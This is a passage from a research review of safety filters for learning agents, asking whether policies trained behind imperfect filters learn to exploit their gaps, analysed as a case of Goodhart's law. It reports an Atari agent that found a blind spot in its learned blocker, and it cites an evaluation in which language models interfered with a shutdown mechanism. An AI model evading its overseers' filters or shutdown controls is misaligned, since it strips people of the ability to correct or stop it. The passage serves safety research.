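So training behind a filter improves performance, but it is harder to tell from the results whether it also teaches a policy to exploit the filter's errors. The learned filter was imperfect, since one simulated game in ten still included a violation. But the safe rate of 90.0% is within the range of the baselines that used the filter only at deployment (84.3% to 91.5%), so there is no sign that training behind it made violations more common. The game gave the policies little incentive to find gaps, because a robot that fell or left the field lost. The critics' argument is about cases where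 exploiting a gap earns more reward than playing safely.

### The same adaptation with a flawed filter

An older experiment, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), had such a gap. A person watched a learning agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic move. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person and used it as the filter instead. The agent received a penalty whenever it tried a blocked move.

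In the game Road Runner, the researchers counted losing a life on the first level as a catastrophe. Agents have a reason to lose one, because dying at the right moment lets them repeat the level, where points are easier to earn than on the next. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to move along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to stop this because that part of the screen looked unlike its training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no filter.

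The agent had no information about the Blocker except its overrides and penalties, and it found the gap by trial and error. *Turning Safety into Competence* reports that in the touchdown game, learning from overrides led the policies to strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. A learner moves toward whatever the filter allows and the reward favours. It therefore appears to cooperate with a valid filter, which allows only safe behaviour, but it may learn to use a gap that brings reward.

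Saunders and colleagues also tried the reverse combination, a hostile agent with a reliable filter. In Pong, the forbidden zone was a strip near the bottom of the screen, which is easy to recognize. They ran an agent previously rewarded for entering the strip with the Pong Blocker, which stopped every attempt. Together, the two games suggest that the filter's quality mattered more than the agent's original motive, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only one agent in each game.

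### Checking for a motive that isn't there

Critics of the non-adversarial approach can reply that nobody knows how to confirm that an agent has no reason to evade its filter. Watching its behaviour is not enough, because the agent trained with evolution strategies would have passed any test in the simulation, having been rewarded partly for passing. Looking inside the network could fail for the same reason. Langlois and Everitt warn that if a supervisor allows only policies that look understandable, training may favour a network that looks understandable but isn't.

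An agent may also lose a good disposition. After the Pong agent had mastered the game, it still attempted a forbidden move about once in a hundred episodes. Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting, because the attempts stopped when they switched off both further learning and the random choice of moves. While the agent kept learning, the probability it gave to a forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and three in ten.

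Today's language models can have a motive to evade the filter. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an evaluation by Schlatter and colleagues in which some frontier models, given tools and a task to finish, interfered with a mechanism meant to shut them down. Because this was a constructed test, it doesn't show how often such behaviour would happen in ordinary use.

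Supporters of both approaches can answer that the filter and the agent's lack of a motive to evade it are separate layers of protection, and that neither has to be perfect. Arbital would still keep the disconnected computer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. The filter then works the same way whatever the agent wants, and good training reduces how often the filter is needed.

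Training and the filter together protect less than they seem to if a failure of one makes a failure of the other more likely. Suppose training leaves one agent in ten with a motive to evade, and an agent that is looking for a gap finds one half the time. Both layers then fail in one case in twenty. If only one agent in a thousand reaches a gap in tests with harmless agents, using that rate instead would give an estimate of one in ten thousand.

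Training behind the filter makes the layers less independent, because the policy has had millions of steps to discover the errors of the same filter that guards the robot at work. Designers could add a second filter only at deployment, so that the policy has never adapted to its mistakes. This might hurt performance, since policies in the touchdown game that met an unfamiliar filter triggered it often and played worse. The second filter would have to be permissive enough to intervene rarely and still catch what the first one misses.

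## Whether filter exploitation is a case of Goodhart's law

No safety filter can observe safety directly. It computes a verdict from a model and sensor readings, and its designers use that verdict as a proxy for safety. Goodhart's law describes how such proxies tend to fail. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 about monetary policy, and the best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If the law applies to safety filters, critics have a general reason to expect strong agents to break them, even before finding a specific flaw in each one.

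Let c(s, u) be 1 if the filter accepts action u in state s and 0 if it doesn't. Let t(s, u) be 1 if the action is in fact safe, meaning that the system can still avoid failure afterwards. The gap set is then

G = { (s, u) : c(s, u) = 1 and t(s, u) = 0 }

A filter is open to exploitation only if G contains something that the system can reach.

### A gap at the edge and a gap at random

Suppose the braking car's filter assumes brakes of 5 m/s² when they deliver only 4. At 10 m/s the filter lets the car come within 10 m of the wall, but the car needs 12.5 m to stop. The gap at that speed is the 2.5 m band between the two distances. If full braking starts x metres from the wall, with x below 12.5, the car hits it at

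√(100 − 8x) metres per second

A cautious driver who brakes fully 20 m from the wall stops with 7.5 m to spare and never enters the band. A task policy rewarded for keeping up its speed near the wall holds 10 m/s until the filter steps in. A filter that checks continuously steps in at 10 m, and the car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. The reward is highest at the edge of what the filter allows, and that edge is too close to the wall for the car to stop in time.

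Other gaps have nothing to do with an edge. Suppose that in some state the filter accepts 10,000 actions, one of them unsafe. A policy that chooses at random will pick the unsafe one at least once in 1,000 steps with probability

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A policy that knows the rewards and maximizes them takes the unsafe action on the first step if that action has the highest reward. If reward is unrelated to danger, this happens with probability 1 in 10,000, the same as for a single random choice. Over a whole run, the maximizer is safer than a random policy if the state and rewards are the same at every step. It repeats its first action, so its total risk stays at 0.01%, while the random policy's rises to 9.5%. If the actions and rewards are new at every step, both policies have a total risk of 9.5%.

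A modest link between reward and danger changes this a lot. If the unsafe action is 100 times as likely as any other single action to have the highest reward, the maximizer picks it about 1% of the time. With fresh choices at every step, the maximizer is almost certain to pick the unsafe action at least once within 1,000 steps. Optimization is dangerous because of this link, which is strong in the car's case because braking late is both faster and riskier.

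*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models an agent that learns how the world works and then maximizes an imperfect reward that depends only on outcomes. The paper gives conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe but a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe. One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would rarely get a code change accepted and would be even less likely to cause a blackout.

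This is consistent with the 9.5% risk from random choice because the two cases differ in how many steps a failure takes. In the example with 10,000 actions, one bad action is enough. If failure took five particular actions in a row, each a 1-in-10,000 choice, a random policy would find the sequence about once in 10²⁰ attempts, whereas a planner could find it by searching for high reward. Random testing therefore provides little evidence about gaps that take several steps to reach.

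### Four ways a measure can fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four forms in 2018. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a post by a co-author of the taxonomy, summarize them. Neither work discusses safety filters, but all four forms have a counterpart in a filtered system.

*Regressional* Goodhart happens because anyone who selects for a measure also selects for its error. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone gets tall players who are less good than their height suggests. In a filter with a learned value function, the fallback policy takes the action with the highest estimated safety, so it favours actions that the network overrates. The task policy doesn't select on the verdict like this, since an accepted action earns nothing extra for being more acceptable. Suppose the fallback policy chooses among five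 escape manoeuvres that each have a true margin of 1 m, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 m. The manoeuvre that looks best will have an estimated margin of about 2.2 m on average, but a true margin of 1 m. The monitor accepts an action if the best escape from the resulting state looks safe enough, so overestimating that escape's margin makes the whole filter too permissive.

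In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization leads to unusual situations in which the measure no longer tracks the goal. *Embedded Agency* observes that typical outputs avoid this problem and that optimizing too hard leads outside the typical range. Behind a filter, the pursuit of reward takes the system out of that range. The car in the 2.5 m band is one example, because ordinary drivers brake long before that point and would never reveal the error. The Road Runner agent that waited in the corner of the screen is another.

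*Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on the world changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. If the car's brakes delivered 5 m/s² when new and late braking wore them down to 4, the policy created the gap it later exploited. The post argues that regressional and extremal failures come from over-optimization and can largely be prevented by caution, but that causal failures are harder to prevent. Telling an AI to keep its impact small won't help, the post argues, because the AI would predict its impact with the same mistaken causal model that led to the bad decision. The same argument applies to filters, since a filter whose world model has no link from braking to wear will predict no harm from late braking, however carefully it checks. The post also predicts that such mistakes will appear more in deployment than in tests, because test environments usually leave out the complications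 that cause them.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires an agent that takes the measure into account and acts to influence it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied language models trained against a learned reward and described this form as the policy actively manipulating the proxy. They judged the models of the time too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for more capable ones. The equivalent for a safety filter would be a task policy that had worked out where the filter's model is wrong and deliberately exploited those errors.

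The post on the taxonomy adds a variant called the cobra effect, in which a regulator ties the agent's incentives to the measure, giving the agent a reason to distort it. The penalty for overrides described in the last section does this by making the filter's verdict part of what the policy optimizes, though only up to the point of acceptance. Without the penalty, the verdict only limits what the policy can do.

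### A constraint has no high score

Defenders of filters have a good argument against the analogy. An agent that maximizes a reward always gains from a higher one, so it keeps moving into regions where nobody has checked the measure. A filter is a constraint that only passes or blocks an action, so an action deep inside the safe set scores no better than one at the edge. And if the filter has a sound certificate with true premises, the agent can't reach anything in G, however hard it searches. Goodhart's law then doesn't apply, because it requires a measure that can diverge from the goal.

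A constraint can also be wrong in a harmless direction. A reward, by contrast, has to rank the best options correctly, and an error in either direction can put the wrong one on top. The car's filter needs only a premise such as "the brakes deliver at least 4 m/s²", which is true whether they deliver 4, 4.5 or 5. Assuming 4 instead of 5 adds 2.5 m to the calculated stopping distance at 10 m/s and removes the gap.

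Critics can reply that the agent still chooses the action with the highest reward among those the filter accepts, and that this action is often at the edge of what the filter allows, as it is for the car. Some kinds of certificate protect against this selection better than others.

### Worst-case proofs

A worst-case proof for a filter covers every task policy, by the induction given earlier. If the proof's premises are true, no form of Goodhart's law can affect that filter.

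*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) contrasts classical filters with learned ones and identifies the main premises of classical filters: the designers know the dynamics and have specified the failure set well. The car with weak brakes violates the first premise, even though the reasoning in its certificate is correct.

### Statistical bounds over sampled states

When nobody can write down the dynamics, a team can test the filter instead. Suppose it draws 30,000 accepted actions at random, along with the states in which they occur, tries each one, and finds them all safe. It can then state with 95% confidence that at most about 1 in 10,000 accepted actions is unsafe.

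The figure holds for actions drawn in the same way as the sample. If the team drew the car's positions evenly from a 25 km road leading to the wall, always at 10 m/s, the 2.5 m band would make up one position in 10,000, and the certificate would be correct. The policy rewarded for speed would still drive into the band on every trip. This changes how often each state comes up, and the certificate does not cover such a change.

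Statisticians call this requirement *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the new case in with the test cases would change none of the probabilities. The requirement fails if the task policy keeps learning after the test, or if a new policy is put behind an old filter. A weaker bound still holds if the new policy visits no combination of state and action more than k times as often as the sampling did, since the unsafe share can then grow at most k-fold. With k at 100, the bound of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 100. But the car's policy heads for one narrow band, which can make k so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

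The team could instead collect its sample while the finished policy drives, and then stop the policy from learning. The sample would include the band as often as the policy visits it, so the crashes would show up in the test. But the team would lose the main advantage of a filter, because it would have to run a new test every time the agent changed.

### Adaptive bounds on the average error

Cao and Bansal work on filters for robots that use camera images and a learned world model to predict the future. Their filter becomes more cautious as the model's errors grow. At each step, it compares the state it predicted with the state it infers from the new image. It sets a radius around its next prediction and judges the proposed action by the least safe state within that radius.

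A method called *adaptive conformal inference* sets the radius. The designers choose a target miss rate α, where a miss is a step at which the prediction error exceeds the radius. The radius at step t is large enough to cover a share 1 − αₜ of past errors, and after each step the filter updates

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers αₜ and widens the next radius, while a good prediction lets it shrink. After T steps the method guarantees

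|share of misses − α| ≤ (max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (Tλ)

The bound holds for any data, even if a hostile policy picks every state, so in this respect it is much stronger than a test on sampled states. But it controls only the average miss rate. With α and λ both at 0.05, the share of misses over 1,000 steps lies between 3% and 7%, so up to 70 steps can fall outside the radius. A miss doesn't have to cause a crash, but the bound doesn't restrict when misses occur, and a single miss at the wrong moment can crash a car that is approaching a wall.

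The update rule can even help the policy. With these settings, each good prediction raises αₜ by 0.0025 and each miss lowers it by 0.0475, so 19 well-predicted steps make up for one miss. If a policy drives predictably along an empty road and then does something the model handles badly, the filter will have relaxed just beforehand. The policy doesn't have to plan this, because any long quiet stretch before a difficult manoeuvre has the same effect.

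Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, since a very large one would take in states that make no physical sense. They set the cap from a set of recorded runs, and with it exchangeability returns as a premise. If a new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, then with a chosen probability the share of misses stays below

α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (Tλ)

where α_traj is the share of errors that the designers ignored in each recorded run when they set the cap. With α_traj also at 0.05, the limit is 12%, or 120 steps in 1,000. A policy that steers into conditions unlike the recorded runs can need a radius larger than the cap, and then the filter can't widen it enough however often it misses.

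So only the worst-case proof rules out a gap for every policy. The other two certificates limit how often something goes wrong, but a maximizer that benefits from a rare failure will make it frequent or choose when it happens.

### Theorems about imperfect measures

Formal work on Goodhart's law deals mostly with rewards. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure M as the true goal T plus an error E,

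M = T + E

and ask what happens to T among the options with the highest M. When E is independent of T, the answer depends on how often E takes extreme values. With normally distributed goals and errors, the correlation between M and T among the top options sinks toward zero, but extremely slowly. With a goal limited to a fixed range and exponentially distributed errors, the goal stops improving at some point and then stays level. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation turns negative, and pushing M higher does harm.

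The paper turns this into a rule of thumb for errors with thick tails. If M and T have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than about the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. With normal distributions, a higher measure still brings a higher goal, provided that the goal varies more than the error. They also construct a case in which large errors occur mostly where the goal is low. In that case, maximizing the measure drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when extreme errors are rarer. The outcome therefore depends on where large errors occur as well as how often. The paper leaves adversarial agents to future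 work.

None of this applies directly to a filter's verdict. The error in a yes-or-no verdict is −1, 0 or 1 and has no tail, and nobody can select more strictly on the verdict than by requiring a yes. The results do carry over to the reward among accepted actions. Let p be the unsafe share of accepted actions, and let U(r) and S(r) be the shares of unsafe and safe ones that pay more than r. Among accepted actions that pay more than r, the unsafe share is

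p·U(r) / (p·U(r) + (1 − p)·S(r))

Suppose p is 1 in 10,000, the rewards of safe actions are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the rewards of unsafe actions are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation.

| Reward above | Accepted actions that pay this much | Unsafe share among them |
|---|---|---|
| any | all | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 0.22% |
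| 4 | 1 in 29,500 | 6.7% |
| 6 | 1 in 240 million | 76% |

An agent that compares a few dozen actions is nearly as safe as one that picks at random, but an agent that can search hundreds of millions will usually choose an unsafe action that the filter misses. The filter and its error rate are the same in every row. If unsafe actions had a lower average reward, around −2, the trend would reverse, and among actions with a reward above 4, only about three in a billion would be unsafe.

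A *quantilizer* limits this effect by picking an action at random from the top few per cent instead of always taking the best one. If one accepted action in 10,000 is unsafe and the agent picks from the top 1%, the unsafe action can make up at most 1% of that group, even if it has the highest reward. This caps the risk per choice, but the agent gives up some reward and the risk still adds up over many choices. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) recommends designs of this kind over relying on training alone.

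### When a small error is enough

Cross and colleagues ask how accurate a measure has to be before optimizing it can't end in catastrophe. In the simplest of their three models, the world has finitely many states, each with a true value between 0 and 1, and training guarantees that the agent's values are wrong for at most a share β of the states. They call the agent's values catastrophic if every sufficiently strong optimizer of them, from any starting point, ends up in a state with the lowest true value. If no state has a true value of 1, the agent's values can be catastrophic even when β allows only one wrong state. In their example, a railway junction has four switch settings, one of which makes two trains crash. An agent that values the other three settings correctly but gives the crash a value of 1 will choose the crash.

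Perfect states make the result much milder. If N₁ of the N states have value 1 and the true values take at least three levels, catastrophic values require

β ≥ (N₁ + 1) / N

Nearly the same holds for two levels, the case closest to a safe-or-unsafe constraint. If 900 of 1,000 states are safe, the agent's values would have to be wrong in about 900 states, which seems encouraging for filters.

But the theorem is about an agent that optimizes only the imperfect measure. If a filter wrongly accepts one unsafe state along with the 900 safe ones, an agent that optimizes only for acceptance could end up in any of the 901, so the error doesn't count as catastrophic. A task policy has its own reward, which it uses to choose among the accepted states. If the unsafe state has the highest reward, one error in 1,000 is enough to lead the policy there. The theorems also establish only that catastrophic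 values exist within the tolerance, not how likely training is to produce them.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) comes closer to addressing constraints. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, and a robot's reward includes only some of them. The paper proves that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. It also proves that, under certain conditions, the loss to people can be arbitrarily large if the lowest level of at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

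The same paper shows that the problem disappears if the robot has to keep all unmentioned attributes unchanged. A safety filter does something similar by setting a floor under each attribute it protects. The first theorem predicts that the agent will use up the whole margin down to the floor, just as the speed-seeking policy uses every metre the filter allows. This does no harm if the floor is in the right place. The list of floors also has to be complete, because the second theorem shows that one attribute without a floor can be enough for an unlimited loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to hold a large and unknown set of attributes fixed.

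### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) claim that for general-purpose AI, nobody can find in advance the point beyond which optimization becomes harmful. They reason that a trained model never satisfies its objective exactly, and that the objective never captures exactly what the developers want. According to theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, whether the remaining error is harmless depends on the tail of its distribution. Knowing the tail would require writing down the true goal, which is impossible for something as vague and varied as human preferences. The paper concludes that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimize.

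The paper argues for this claim but does not prove it. The results it cites cover particular families of distributions, as the paper acknowledges, and they do not prove that harmful over-optimization is a plausible default. Even if nobody can write down the goal, it may not follow that nobody can bound the error.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimized imperfect rewards in many small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimization grew stronger. They explain this geometrically, representing each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so that all possible policies together form a solid with flat faces. An optimizer at first moves straight toward higher measured reward, which also raises the true reward if the two rewards point in roughly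 similar directions. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Stronger optimization leads to more such turns.

They then assume that the angle between the measured and the true reward is at most θ, and calculate that optimization should stop once the gain in measured reward per unit of change in the policy falls below a threshold proportional to sin θ. Stopping there prevented the decline in every experiment. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, because the method stops before the reward could start to fall under any reward function within θ of the measured one. If the true angle is larger than θ, the policy can turn out as badly as with no stopping rule.

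So anyone with a correct bound on the error can locate the breaking point, but the two papers disagree on whether such a bound can be obtained. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgments of the true reward. For a physical filter, engineers can often obtain a bound. They can write down the goal "don't hit the wall", and a brake test would show a deceleration of 4 m/s² instead of 5, which puts the breaking point at 12.5 m for a speed of 10 m/s. The claim by Maier and colleagues is more convincing for failures that nobody can define well, such as harm done in conversation.

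### The premises are measures too

The angle θ plays the same role as the disturbance bound of a worst-case filter. Each turns an assumption about the size of an error into a guarantee, which no longer holds if the assumption is false. A worst-case certificate rules out every failure on its list, for every policy, as long as its premises hold. But the premises are themselves proxies, and in this sense filter exploitation is a case of Goodhart's law. For example, the figure of 5 m/s² may come from a test on a dry road with new brakes. It was a good measure of the car's braking until a policy could gain from the difference between the measured and actual braking.

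A certificate can't rule that out because it depends on its premises being true, so engineers have to test those separately. They can use the agent's reward to decide where to start. An error in the braking figure matters most at the distances a fast driver would prefer, so a margin or an extra measurement there is more useful than the same effort on roads where nobody gains by braking late.

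## How learned filters fail, and whether policies reach the failures

A brake test can correct a wrong braking figure because engineers know which number to measure. They have no such number for a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets. Nobody can easily write down how a soft bag moves or from which positions its contents will spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, had the robot learn this from camera images instead. Their *latent safety filter* has three learned parts:

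- The *world model* consists of an encoder, which compresses each image into a list of numbers called the latent state z, and a predictor, which estimates the next latent state from z and an action.
- The *failure classifier* ℓ(z), trained on labelled images, gives a negative number when the image shows a failure, such as sweets on the table.
- The *safety value* V(z) estimates how close the robot will come to failure from z onward if it acts as safely as it can. Reinforcement learning computes it from futures that the world model predicts, so the robot needn't spill more sweets in the process.

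The safety value satisfies

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min { ℓ(z), max over a of E V(z′) }

This is the value function from the first section, except that ℓ replaces the measured margin and an average E over predicted next states z′ replaces the worst disturbance. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes the learning converge. The filter again checks V at the predicted next state, but V must now exceed a small threshold.

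Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. The filter wrongly rated 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe, so about one in 250 of the states it accepted was a gap. In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block without toppling the red blocks on either side. The filter cut the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%, but with 50 runs with the filter and 50 without, the difference could be partly chance. On a real arm, the filter reduced the number of runs with spilled sweets by 63.6%. With 15 runs each, that would mean a drop from 11 to 4.

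The researchers trained the task policies without the filter and kept them fixed during these tests, so the policies could not learn from its overrides. But the block-lifting policy and its filter came from the same world model. Where that model is too optimistic, the same error may lead the policy to treat an action as rewarding and the filter to classify it as safe.

### How one wrong prediction opens a gap

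An optimistic error in one state spreads to others, because the safety value always assumes the best available escape. Suppose a learned model of the braking car is correct except when the car is moving at 10 m/s, 6 m from the wall. In that state, the model predicts that full braking will stop the car 2 m short of the wall. The car actually needs 10 m to stop, so it would hit the wall at about 6.3 m/s.

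The car can reach that state from any greater distance by holding its speed, so the computed value is at least 2 m along the whole approach. This one wrong prediction therefore makes the filter accept a speed of 10 m/s at every distance between 6 and 10 m, a gap 4 m long. At 11 m, full braking would stop the car with 1 m to spare, but the fallback policy holds the car's speed because the wrongly predicted 2 m is larger, and the car crashes.

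Pessimistic errors do less harm because they only rule out escapes that would have worked. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on drives in which the car never turned right. The resulting filter rated states as unsafe when only a right turn could prevent a collision.

Discounting can open gaps even when the world model is perfect. Suppose ℓ is 1 until an unavoidable failure N steps away and −1 from then on. The formula then gives

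V = 1 − 2γᴺ

With γ = 0.95, V is positive whenever the failure is 14 or more steps away. By the time V turns negative, nothing can prevent the failure. A threshold of 0.3, which was used on the real arm, raises the limit from 14 steps to 21, and a γ closer to 1 raises it further.

### Unfamiliar situations

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows a world model making an error of this kind. The model's training images never showed the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the researchers had the model predict a drive into that region, the car in its predicted images jumped from there to a safe spot.

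The UNISafe filter trains several predictors on the same data and measures how much they disagree about the next latent state. Strong disagreement suggests that the training data contained nothing similar, so the filter counts the prediction as a failure. The safety value then steers the robot away from both unfamiliar situations and known dangers.

The researchers tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 random starting positions.

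| Filter | Failed runs | Successful runs | Runs with neither | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe prevented about half of the failures but overrode more than a third of the actions. The task policy was again fixed, and it had also generated the filter's 3,000 training runs, so the test covered mostly behaviour familiar to the filter. A policy trained for longer, or for another reward, might have reached less familiar states.

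One policy in this study, the fallback policy, did train against the filter's learned value. Seo and colleagues found that the fallback of the ordinary latent filter proposed unfamiliar actions whose safety the value overestimated. This is direct evidence that optimization can find errors in a learned safety value. But the fallback policy maximizes that value alone, whereas a task policy would encounter the same errors only if pursuing its reward led it to them.

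UNISafe sets its disagreement threshold by conformal calibration on recorded runs, which limits how often the filter misclassifies a familiar situation as unfamiliar. Calibration doesn't limit the opposite error, which opens gaps in the filter, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar situations. The paper also warns that a prediction can be wrong in a familiar situation.

### Predictors that agree and are all wrong

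Cao and Bansal built an example of such an error. They trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as before. The disagreement score was no higher inside the zone than outside it, since all the predictors had learned from the same drives and made the same mistake. Cars with UNISafe and two other latent filters hit an obstacle. The adaptive filter described in the last section compares each prediction with the next camera image. The error jumped as the car entered the zone, and the filter steered the car away in time.

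They then ran 480 trials on a real robot arm tipping a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings, rather than running a task policy, with each of four filters under each of three conditions. Under normal conditions, all the filters rescued many of the failed recordings. When the tomato was jerked out of the dustpan, only UNISafe and the adaptive filter still did. When the camera images arrived late, the adaptive filter rescued twice as many as the next best filter.

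A recording can't react to an override, so these trials don't test whether a policy would learn to get around the filter. A separate simulation used a fixed policy trained by imitation. When the researchers introduced errors into the world model's timing or images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled the arm.

The adaptive filter can respond to an error only after an image does not match a prediction. This works when the error builds up over several steps, as in the slippery zone, but not when the first wrong prediction leads to the failure. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

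A filter can also be too optimistic because it averages over predictions. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement can succeed or flip the egg over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, which the camera can't show. If a movement leaves a margin of 1 nine times out of ten and −1 the tenth time, the average is 0.8, and the filter accepts it.

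Seo and Bajcsy therefore bring back the adversary from the differential game, but it now picks the worst next latent state instead of a gust of wind. An unrestricted adversary can pick latent states that correspond to nothing physical, which makes the filter refuse safe actions. So they limit it to predictions that are close to the model's own and resemble the training data. On a real robot arm, this reduced failures from 44% to 13%. The filter corrects the output of an existing policy, so this result also doesn't show what a policy could learn about the filter.

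### What the encoder leaves out

Even with a perfect predictor, a filter can fail if the encoder discards information needed to judge safety. Suppose an encoder for the braking car keeps the distance to the wall but drops the speed. At 20 m from the wall, a car moving at 10 m/s can stop and one moving at 20 m/s can't, yet both have the same latent state. The filter must either reject both, which is too strict, or accept both, which leaves a gap.

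Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured how often this happens. They sorted recorded moves into cells, each containing similar latent states and similar actions, and defined the *overlap* as the share of safe moves whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded unsafe move has to refuse all the safe moves in those cells. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe moves such a filter can refuse.

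In the test, a ball rolled through a simulated maze with a randomly placed block. The researchers compared three encoders and gave each the same kind of classifier, which could also make different decisions within a cell. They used conformal calibration to set each threshold so that the filter would accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted | Unsafe actions accepted where the block was the danger |
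|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own, trained without safety labels | 96–97% | 30.2% | 1.8% | 15.3% |
| World model's own, trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Separate encoder, trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The last column matters most for the critics' argument. All three filters met the 2% target across all unsafe actions, but the filter with the ordinary encoder accepted a much larger share of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. To check whether each encoder kept information about the block, the researchers used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter with the ordinary encoder gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, and in 116 pairs it accepted the unsafe action.

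The calibration used random actions. If a planner's best route runs past the block and the block causes every danger on that route, the relevant error rate is about 15%, not 2%. This can happen even if the planner has no information about the filter. Mootz and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the bound to actions that a planner proposes.

They did run a planner behind each filter. It compared hundreds of candidate plans in the world model without using the filter, so it did not adapt to it. With no filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The ordinary encoder's filter cut these collisions to 1% and 3%, but the planner then reached only 39% of the goals. With the separate encoder and a slightly stricter classifier, it again reached 72% of the goals, and 6% of runs ended against a wall and 1% against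 the block.

### Policies that train behind a learned filter

The task policy in *FAITH* learns with the filter in place, so it has a chance to discover the filter's errors. A learned function Q(s, a) estimates the worst harm that will follow action a in state s, with positive values meaning a violation. The filter is a network trained to minimize

‖executed action − proposed action‖² + λ · max { 0, Q(s, executed action) + δ }

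The first term keeps corrections small. The second penalizes actions that Q rates as unsafe or within a margin δ of unsafe, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

The filter stays frozen while the task policy updates, and then learns from a store of old and new experience. When the policy runs into a gap during training, the failure enters the store and the filter can learn to close the gap. The store also holds runs by the fallback policy. When the researchers left these out, the average share of safe runs in their simplest test fell from 100% to 84%, possibly because nothing corrected Q's errors about the actions the fallback selects.

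With the filter, a simulated humanoid robot walking near protected areas entered one in about 2 of 4,096 runs, compared with about 800 without it. The filtered robot earned 97% of the unfiltered robot's reward. When the researchers pushed the robot hard at the start, 14.5% of runs ended in a violation, though some violations were probably unavoidable. The paper's lemma covers only perfect filters, and the paper lists discounting, the finite λ and learning errors as reasons the deployed controller has no formal guarantee.

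The simplest test is the most informative about exploitation. A point moves along a line with limited acceleration and has to stay between −1 and 1, but the reward is highest at −2 and 2, so a policy can earn more by leaving the safe region. The researchers used the same algorithm to train policies behind several filters. One was a barrier filter whose simplified model assumes that the point can change its speed instantly.

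| Filter during training and testing | Average return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible safe controller, for comparison | −219.4 | 100% |
| *FAITH*, filter and policy trained together | −220.6 | 100% |
| *FAITH*, finished filter frozen, new policy | −221.1 | 99.98% |
| *FAITH*, maximum λ halved | −220.5 | 99.99% |
| *FAITH*, maximum λ quartered | −208.2 | 0.01% |
| Simplified barrier filter, strict setting | −241.4 | 99.95% |
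| Simplified barrier filter, permissive setting | −187.5 | 0% |

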